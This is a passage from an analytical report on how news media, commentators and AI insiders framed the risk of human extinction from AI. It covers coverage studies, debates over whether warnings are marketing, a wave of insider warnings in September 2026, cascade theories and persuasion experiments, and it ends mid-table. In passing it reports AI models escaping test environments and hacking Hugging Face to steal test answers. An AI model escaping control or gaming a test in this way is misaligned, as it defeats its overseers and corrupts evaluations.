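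Two coders also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 per cent. They agreed on more than 75 per cent of sentences, which is only moderate agreement, but both found a shift far too large for coding error to explain.

Ryazanov and colleagues attribute the shift largely to specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams, rather than to extinction. Mentions of vague threats also roughly doubled, to between 28 and 31 per cent of the later sentences, and some readers may well have taken phrases like "the dangers of AI" to include extinction. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

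### Differences by country and political leaning

Allaham and colleagues' larger sample runs from January 2022 to October 2024. Of the articles about harms, 50.6 per cent covered societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 per cent covered legal matters and rights. Existential risk came fifth of the six categories, ahead of environmental damage at 1.86 per cent. The existential risk category included loss of control that leads to war, so articles about extinction were probably even rarer. Many articles about AI reported no harm, and existential risk appeared in fewer than 3 per cent of the 42,853 AI articles the team started with.

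European and Middle Eastern outlets mentioned existential risk most often, in 9 per cent of articles about harms, and African outlets least often. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent). The team could read only English articles outside paywalls, about a quarter of its selection, so these figures may not hold for subscription newspapers.

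The same team's *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers six countries over the same period. It uses different categories and has a much better F1 score, 0.90. Social, economic and environmental harm appeared in 44.6 per cent of South African articles about AI's harms, compared with 25.1 per cent of Israeli ones. Australian and British outlets covered malicious use the most, at about 38 per cent, and American outlets the least, at 31.1 per cent.

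Within the United States, the team compared outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check.

| Risk covered | Left-leaning US outlets | Right-leaning US outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The surprising figure for discrimination shows why the counts have to be read alongside the articles themselves. Right-leaning outlets were often complaining about bias against conservatives, and left-leaning outlets about harm to people of colour. Extinction had no category of its own and was counted under failures of AI systems. In that category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on catastrophe and loss of control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots. This fits the 27-country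 result but does not independently confirm it, because both studies draw on the same database. The right-leaning group is also small, at about 460 articles.

North American news about AI is more negative than AI news elsewhere, but North American news about other subjects is more negative still. Piper and Pearman had two language models assess 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, from outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The models classed 33.1 per cent of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent elsewhere and 40.8 per cent of North American articles on other subjects. Piper and Pearman also extracted a "moral" from each story. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral, and the gap shrank to 5 points after an adjustment for negative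 tone. That adjustment may remove too much, since an article that warns about AI is negative partly because of the warning. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence that the negativity of North American coverage is not specific to AI.

Two more recent counts track AI as a whole and do not separate out extinction risk. Simon's *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0* found AI in about 10 per cent of stories from more than 1,600 English-language outlets between January 2025 and June 2026, and climate change in about 2 per cent. Its data end before the warnings of September 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that monitors reports of AI incidents, says coverage of such incidents has grown lately but has fallen as a share of all AI news.

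### Competing frames

Journalists and commentators who write about extinction from AI disagree about how to frame it, and some present it as a mortal danger. *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) cites a New York Times article headlined "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", in which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described losing sleep over the possibility that an AI would engineer a pathogen to eliminate humanity. In this frame, companies are building something they cannot control, and the natural remedy is to make them stop.

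Critics on the left often regard the same warnings as a distraction. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declines to guess whether the executives believe what they say, but argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid harms that people already know about. She finds it suspicious that the warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* gives her some support, because it describes a survey in which existential risk was not among researchers' top ten concerns. Up to October 2024, though, articles on societal risks outnumbered those on existential risk by about seven to one, so extinction can hardly have crowded present harms out of the news. The evidence Morris cites suggests that it does not crowd them out of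 people's minds either.

Others think companies are using fear to sell. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), journalist Karl Bode writes that the technology industry "convinced the press to hyperventilate" in September 2026. He accepts that hasty use of AI could kill many people, but thinks the coverage was about something else.

In the race frame, the danger is that China will get ahead. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Scott Bessent, a member of President Trump's cabinet, promised to look into claims that Chinese developers were training models on the outputs of American ones, and said the government might impose sanctions. The race frame and the extinction warning share the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. Jacob Coxon drew the opposite conclusion from that premise, telling Fox News that an arms race would be disastrous and that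 there was "no other choice but to cooperate internationally".

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can do harm but argue that emergency measures would be out of proportion. If businesses, regulators and workers need years to adapt to each advance, they argue, society has time to correct its mistakes.

### Sorting the claims

Morris's VET framework sorts views of AI by valence (how good or bad someone thinks AI is), effectiveness (how well they think it works) and trajectory (how fast they expect it to improve, spread and change society). Combinations of the three produce four common narratives.

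| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | An example Morris gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity" |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's book *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's essay |

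In the table, hype and doom differ on only one question. That helps explain how Dario Amodei could write "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about AI's utopian promise, and also sign the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The table also separates sceptics who think AI barely works from those who think it works but will spread slowly.

The framework works poorly for other disputes. It classifies beliefs about the technology, but the marketing and distraction frames are mainly about the people who issue warnings and the attention they receive. Lennard's argument does not depend on the answers to Morris's three questions. People who hold the race frame consider powerful AI good in American hands and bad in Chinese ones, so the frame is not consistently positive or negative about the technology.

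Morris's framework also omits probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent falls into the same category as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is nearly certain of it. Morris acknowledges that some signatories of the 2023 statement may only have meant that the risk was not zero. Her framework is meant to help people "vet" claims, but they cannot use it to identify which claims are exaggerated. She describes catastrophe as extremely improbable without arguing for that estimate, which anyone who accepts the extinction warning would dispute.

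The framework also leaves out what should be done, which is central to framing in Entman's sense. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) includes that question. It draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and software analysis of millions of articles and posts to identify three recurring debates: how developers create AI, what sort of mind it has, if any, and how people should use it, including whether to slow its development or speed it up. The third debate would distinguish Coxon from someone who shares his view of the technology but wants America to build it faster.

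### Whether extinction talk is marketing

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings about AI risk can be sincere and still work as marketing. "If AI can wipe out civilization," he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will pay such prices only for an extraordinarily powerful technology.

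Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that companies rely on fear to win customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. The commercials made AI look helpful and harmless, though companies could still be using talk of danger to impress investors.

Warning about AI's dangers did not bring Anthropic much media attention in 2025 either. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, an analysis of 12,000 articles by the media-monitoring firm Carma, found that Anthropic received 4 per cent of the coverage of AI companies and OpenAI 22 per cent. It also found that Anthropic's emphasis on safety brought it no substantial advantage in tone. The analysis did not measure sales or investment, and it predates the events of September 2026. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell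 during that month's warnings, which is some evidence against the theory that fear attracts capital, though share prices move for many reasons.

Another version of the charge is that companies seek regulatory capture by frightening the public into accepting rules that their competitors cannot meet. The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accused Anthropic of this after Coxon resigned. Its main evidence was that officers of three AI safety groups shared his post within 15 minutes, and that all three groups or their affiliates had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. People who have worked on the same cause for years would also share such a post quickly, so the timing is weak evidence of coordination. Coxon denied coordinating his resignation with anyone.

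Lobbying is stronger evidence for this version. Platformer reports that Anthropic has lobbied for restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, and that OpenAI has reportedly lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models. Such rules would hurt competitors more than the companies asking for them. But someone who sincerely thinks powerful models are too dangerous to release could also support them. Amodei says Anthropic does not want to ban open models as a category.

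Statements are more informative when people lose something by making them. Coxon reportedly loses his Anthropic shares by leaving, because they will not vest, although The Daily Wire points out that he may still own part of OpenAI. His account of private conversations matters more, because if extinction talk were a sales device, executives should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon wrote that many of them "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear privately. He is a single witness, but Evan Hubinger and other colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him about the danger.

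Incidents are harder to dismiss as publicity than predictions are. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Some people on social media called it a marketing stunt. Platformer's writer, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI failed to notice for several days and that law enforcement became involved. OpenAI's safety policy also commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, so proof of such abilities could delay its work. The writer concedes that a company might try to present a security failure as a sign of capability, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

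Internal emails and board papers would be the best way to tell these readings apart. If they showed executives planning to raise money on warnings they privately considered absurd, the marketing charge would be hard to rebut. Lobbying records are another test, since a company that fears extinction should support limits on itself as well as its rivals. The present evidence counts against a deliberate hoax but fits Serazio's milder claim that sincere warnings can be good for business. Even proof of a cynical motive would not settle whether the danger is real, and concern about it began decades before the accused companies existed.

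### Fiction, books and online creators

Science fiction gives many people their first picture of dangerous AI. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* mentions articles on extinction that were illustrated with a robot from the *Terminator* films, though it adds that industry leads AI coverage as a whole and that this coverage is far from mostly negative. Nicholas Diakopoulos, a co-author of the two studies of AI risks in the news, complained of "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding of AI" in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

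Comparing AI to science fiction can make the risk seem either serious or silly. Coxon called AI "basically out of science fiction" to convey how serious it is, but a reader who thinks of killer robots may find the idea childish. The films also misrepresent the argument, which doesn't depend on AI having malice or a robot body. After the Hugging Face attack, one sceptic told Platformer's writer that the models had merely learned such behaviour from hacker stories and science fiction. The writer replied that people should worry more if machines can learn to go rogue from stories.

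The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, frames the risk with a cause, a consequence and an obvious remedy. The book relies on thought experiments, a method that Morris traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known example is a superintelligence that destroys humanity while turning the planet's resources into paperclips. A thought experiment can show that an outcome is possible and how it might happen, but not that it is nearly certain. The title therefore depends on the further claim that almost any superintelligence would end up with goals incompatible with human survival.

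The scenario *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, combines the threat of human extinction with the race against China. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company automates AI research while a Chinese rival tries to catch up. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control. The detail makes the story vivid, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told. However, a dated forecast is easier to check than a general warning.

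Other people spread the warning in short daily updates. *Against the AI framing multiverse* introduces AI Stopwatch, a news digest, also released as a 10-to-20-minute podcast, with the tagline "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". Its readers know how it frames the news and can allow for that. Viewers of online creators who receive campaign money, a practice The Washington Post reported on in April 2026, will find this harder unless the creators disclose who is paying them. The content analyses by Ryazanov, Allaham and their colleagues cover only news sites, so people who learn about AI mainly from videos and podcasts may hear about extinction much more or much less often than those counts suggest.

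## Why some warnings from inside AI companies spread and others did not

Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million views. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic seven months later drew 169 million views within five days.

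Seniority doesn't explain why some warnings spread and others did not. Coxon was 27, worked on training new models, and had been at Anthropic for four months. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that more senior people had said much the same thing before. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and told The New York Times that he no longer thought general AI was decades away. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike amid disputes over safety.

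Hinton gave his warning in a newspaper interview, so it has no comparable view count. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Sharma's figure covers only the first 48 hours. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views after about 44 hours, when Forlini (2026) wrote about it for Fortune, so the ratio of Coxon's views to Sharma's over similar periods was still about 150 to 1.

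Leike's and Coxon's posts also differed in content, though they are often compared and Lichtenberg calls them "nearly identical." Leike complained about priorities inside a company, while Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon's claim includes a date, and readers can understand it without knowing the industry.

### Six days in September

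Industry leaders were already raising the alarm. On Sunday 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and a coordinated slowdown in a blog post. The Wall Street Journal mentioned the post two days later in its exclusive on Coxon's resignation, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Coxon told the Journal that colleagues were using words like "crunchtime" and "endgame", and that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

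On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, 18 minutes after the exclusive appeared, Coxon posted a seven-message thread that accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" and suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied 83 minutes later, according to the timestamps in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent.

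More current employees joined in on Wednesday. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was unsure about literal extinction but found the pace of development terrifying. That night Coxon explained himself to Anderson Cooper on CNN, while Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. Giving up his Anthropic shares may have made Coxon more credible, but it cannot have started the spread, because his post already had more than 115 million views when he disclosed that he had given them up, in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Politicians from both American parties had responded by Thursday.

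On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His other reason for concern was the July incident at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

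1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

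*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes the reply that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted the same day. Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also responded favourably. On Sunday, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger much more than about the remedy. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, whereas Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself.

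According to the Journal, Amodei had already signed an open letter in which more than 1,000 AI researchers asked for a way to slow development if necessary, so his essay was probably not a concession forced by Coxon. Coxon may have influenced when the essay was published and how many people read it, but probably had little effect on Amodei's views.

### How cascades work

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a claim spreads because repetition makes it seem more plausible. People tend to consider a danger more likely when it comes to mind easily. As people repeat a vivid claim, it comes to mind more easily, so more people believe and repeat it and more journalists cover it, even without new evidence. If such a cascade explains what happened in September, belief should have risen even among people who learned nothing new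 about AI, and it should fall as the repetition stops.

YouGov's polling only partly fits this. Conservatives must have heard the claim many times in September, yet YouGov found them no more concerned about AI ending humanity than they were in 2023. But concern in the whole population had dipped in between, so conservatives' concern may have fallen and then recovered.

In an information cascade, people copy others because they reasonably assume that the others know something. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that each person has private evidence that points the right way 60 per cent of the time. They give their verdicts one after another, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first person endorses the claim, and so does the second. A third person, whose own evidence points against it, can calculate the odds that it is true:

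(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.8 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 1.14

The third person weighs the two earlier endorsements against their own contrary evidence. The second endorsement counts for less than the first because it may have come from a coin toss, but the odds that the claim is true are still above 1, so the third person endorses it too. Everyone after that makes the same calculation and does the same, whatever their own evidence.

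In the cascade model, an outsider who sees the first two endorsements should put the probability that the claim is true at 63 per cent. Two million more endorsements should not change that figure, because they carry no information. A false claim gets two endorsements at the start 28 per cent of the time. Such a cascade depends heavily on who speaks first, and a credible public contradiction can easily reverse it. In Coxon's case, one such contradiction hardly spread. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised by so definitive a conclusion after "six weeks on the job", which understated Coxon's time at Anthropic. The copy of his reply in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) shows about 20,000 views. X only loosely resembles the model, because people see many verdicts at once and often share posts they disagree with.

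The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the September events a preference cascade, in which people reveal opinions they already held. In a group of five employees who privately share a fear, the first might speak regardless, the second once one colleague has spoken, the third once two have, and so on, until all five have spoken. But if the second employee needs to hear two colleagues first, nobody follows the first speaker. The two groups have the same fear and are almost equally willing to speak, but outsiders would see a unanimous workforce in one and a lone dissenter in the other. The difference between Sharma's colleagues and Coxon's might have been no larger than that.

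This theory predicts a sudden burst of people saying they had thought so all along, and that is roughly what happened. Wang called Coxon's view a common sentiment among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. A preference cascade is also harder to undo than an information cascade, because people have put their own views on record. But Zeteo selected nine people who shared the alarm, so its list doesn't include employees who disagreed or kept quiet. The belief also wasn't much of a secret, since some of the industry's most influential figures had been giving similar estimates for years, as Axios noted. The cascade may mainly have changed how bluntly their employees were willing to speak.

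### Anger, incidents, confirmation and luck

By September many Americans already disliked the AI industry for other reasons. Lichtenberg reports that three separate trackers of opinion on data centres showed an even three-way split turning into majority opposition in February and March 2026. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 per cent said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about higher electricity rates. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry, but both moved to pause or restrict data centres over the summer.

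This explanation is plausible because someone angry about a power bill has a reason to share a post that calls AI companies reckless, even if they don't expect AI to kill them. But views did not rise steadily with anger. Sharma's warning got a sixth as many views as Leike's, although the industry was less popular by then. Perhaps anger matters only once it is widespread, which it became shortly after Sharma left. A study could test this by looking at who shared Coxon's post and what they had previously posted about data centres or jobs.

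According to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon told Wired that his warning spread because of the recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments. About a week after OpenAI disclosed July's attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models. These events gave the public real examples of AI acting outside its developers' control. Even then, Platformer's writer was surprised by how many educated people dismissed the danger, and weeks passed before any warning spread the way Coxon's did.

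paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives the clearest case for a different cause. On this account, earlier resignations met with silence from the companies, while Coxon's colleagues publicly said he was right, which "turned a resignation into a disclosure". Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views when Zeteo copied it. The post he was replying to, the third in Coxon's thread, had 24.1 million. The confirmation was therefore a major story in itself, and it is easy to see why. A departing employee may have a grievance, but a head of alignment who says that his employer has no plan for controlling superintelligence is taking a professional risk.

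Two facts weaken the argument that agreement by insiders made the warning spread. paddo counts Pachocki among those who confirmed Coxon's account, but the quoted words come from a blog post Pachocki published two days before Coxon resigned. The July letter on pacing also had more than 1,100 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, yet it drew no comparable reaction. If agreement by insiders were enough, the letter should have spread at least as far. The wording may have mattered, since Hubinger wrote bluntly about killing all humans and gave a number, while the letter asked for tools to slow development.

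Some sceptics think agreement within the industry confirms nothing. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball considers extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. A reader who shares that view would see Hubinger's reply as the industry repeating the story.

Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out. X's software decides which posts to show to people who don't follow the author, and it can show a post to many more of them if a few large accounts promote it early. Sharma's post had about 200 views for every repost in its first two days. Coxon's had about 1,000, and Hubinger's reply about 4,300. The September messages may therefore have reached readers through something other than ordinary users' reposts, such as X's recommendations, quotations by famous accounts or links from news sites. Hourly view counts would help to separate luck from confirmation. If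 Coxon's first post began gaining views much faster after Hubinger replied, paddo's argument would be much stronger.

### What so few cases can establish

The July letter makes a useful fifth case, although it was a collective statement and has no view count.

| Episode | Views on X | Most Americans opposed data centres | After the Hugging Face incident | Current insiders publicly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
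| Hinton, May 2023 | No comparable figure | No | No | Unclear |
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | No | No | No |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Opinion was turning | No | No |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No comparable figure | Yes | Yes | Yes, as signatories |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cases of Hinton and Leike show that an eminent or senior messenger is not enough by itself. If the letter is a fair comparison, even the three conditions in the table were not enough together, and Coxon's success also required something else, such as blunt wording, one person's story or luck. But the cases cannot show how much each condition contributed. All three were absent for Leike and present for Coxon, so comparing those two cannot separate their effects.

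Another problem is that commentators chose the cases in September because one had just become famous. The Journal mentions several other researchers who left AI companies over similar worries, and a proper comparison would include all of them. A few social media posts get most of the views, so one huge success among dozens of similar warnings would not be very surprising even if it were mostly due to chance.

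Reach is also not a sign that a warning is true. A warning in September spread 150 times further than one in February, but the danger from AI had not grown by that much. Reach would be a sign of truth only if true warnings tended to spread further than false ones, and nothing in these cases suggests that they do.

What the insiders said is better evidence than how many people saw it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that they work with models weeks before the public sees them. But they also share employers, friends and reading, so their views are far from independent. Their agreement is good evidence that the fear is common in the companies, though whether it is justified depends on the arguments for it.

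### How long the attention lasted

Coxon's post received nearly nine-tenths of its 169 million views within two days. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) includes a copy showing 167 million views on 12 September. The count reached 169 million on the 13th and was the same in Osterhout's copy on the 15th. News coverage lasted longer, and Bode was still complaining about weeks of doomsday stories on 24 September. A YouGov poll taken from 18 to 21 September found concerns about AI "rising quickly".

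Search data for the following month are a poor guide. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 13 October that American searches for "super intelligence" had tripled. But by then President Trump was using the phrase as a new name for AI in general, so many of those searches probably had nothing to do with extinction. News volume would be a better measure, but Simon's large count of AI stories ends in June.

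Later polling mostly concerns AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys in mid-November and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In the Pew Research Center survey he cites, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The 52 per cent is close to what Pew found in both parties in June 2025, so general attitudes seem to have changed little, though people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Asking the Existential Risk Observatory's unprompted question again would be a better test, since its last survey was in August, just before Coxon resigned.

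The discussion lasted longest among the companies and the people who follow them closely. Amodei published a second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz (2026) analysed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By then the discussion had moved from whether AI might kill everyone to principles for legislation, including access for outside evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

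## What urgent warnings change in the people who hear them

Polls taken before and after September 2026 cannot isolate the effect of Jacob Coxon's warning on people's beliefs, because the same people were also hearing about data centres, job losses and break-ins by AI models. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly choosing who reads a warning. If the groups are large enough, they differ only in what they have read, so a gap between their answers shows the effect of the text. Most studies of AI warnings find that people rate the danger somewhat higher afterwards, but several of these studies had no comparison group, and most questioned people straight after the warning.

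### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

The largest experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three of them online between February and June 2024 and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited all 10,800 through Prolific, in samples balanced for ideology and gender.

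The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about existential risks, another's were about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Only the third experiment used all three ratings.

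The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from AI's immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
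|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many will produce some low P values by chance, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

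Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The fall in perceived impact in the second experiment is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05 after the adjustment, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The two impact results differ by about half a point, more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the experiments may have mattered. For instance, half of the second sample lived in the United Kingdom, and participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated them all. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would be a very mild distraction even if real.

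In the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of both kinds about the same, even though existential harms include the end of humanity. Some may have given catastrophes a lower impact score because they did not expect them to happen.

### Distraction of funders, editors and lawmakers

Someone answering a survey can rate extinction as a greater risk without lowering their ratings for bias or job loss. But a foundation that spends a million dollars on extinction risk cannot spend that money on the other problems, and newspaper space and committee hearings are limited in the same way. Many critics who warned of distraction meant this competition for money and attention. According to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature called for serious discussion of actual risks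 "and action to contain them". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

Hoes and Gilardi did not test any of this. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes makes the suitably narrow claim that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result counts against the idea that such talk simply distracts individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

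Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote one of the best-known essays against prioritising extinction risk, has withdrawn both forms of the distraction argument. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying that the coalitions for AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other since President Biden's executive order of 2023, although they are generally unwilling to work together. His concession carries some weight because he was a critic, but it is based on his informed impression rather than on measurement.

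The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk. None of this shows what officials and funders would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

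*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that extinction talk distracts institutions from AI's present harms. In one version, extinction talk brings hype and investment, which draw effort away from those harms. To prove this, a critic must show that investment rose, that extinction talk caused the rise, and that the money displaced work on present harms. The second point looks weak, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper takes another version more seriously, in which technology executives resist regulation and promote self-regulation instead. That could certainly distract lawmakers, but it remains to be shown that extinction talk gave the executives their influence.

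### A talk at Harvard

Listening to a persuasive speaker for an hour is a much stronger treatment than reading five headlines. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Audience members were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

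About 180 people attended, and 89 gave answers that Kestin and Soares could match. The median estimate among those 89 rose from 50 to 70 per cent, while the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The two figures differ so much because people chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent, instead of writing down a number, and the analysis replaced each range with its midpoint. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, could therefore take only seven values, so it could not have risen from 50 by 6 points even if every person's private estimate had.

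The mean summarises the Harvard results better than the median, because one person changing bins can shift the median sharply. Suppose five people choose bins with midpoints of 12.5, 30, 50, 70 and 87.5 per cent, so the median and mean are both 50. If the middle person moves up one bin, the median rises to 70 but the mean rises only to 54. In a group of 89, one such move can still raise the median by 20 points, while raising the mean by about 0.2. Like the median, the mean is approximate, since it treats everyone in a bin as if they had chosen its midpoint.

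Most of the audience, 54 people, chose the same bin both times, while 29 moved to a higher bin and 6 to a lower one. The net change averaged about 16 points across the 35 who moved, a little less than one of the wide middle bins. People new to the subject moved most.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the talk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
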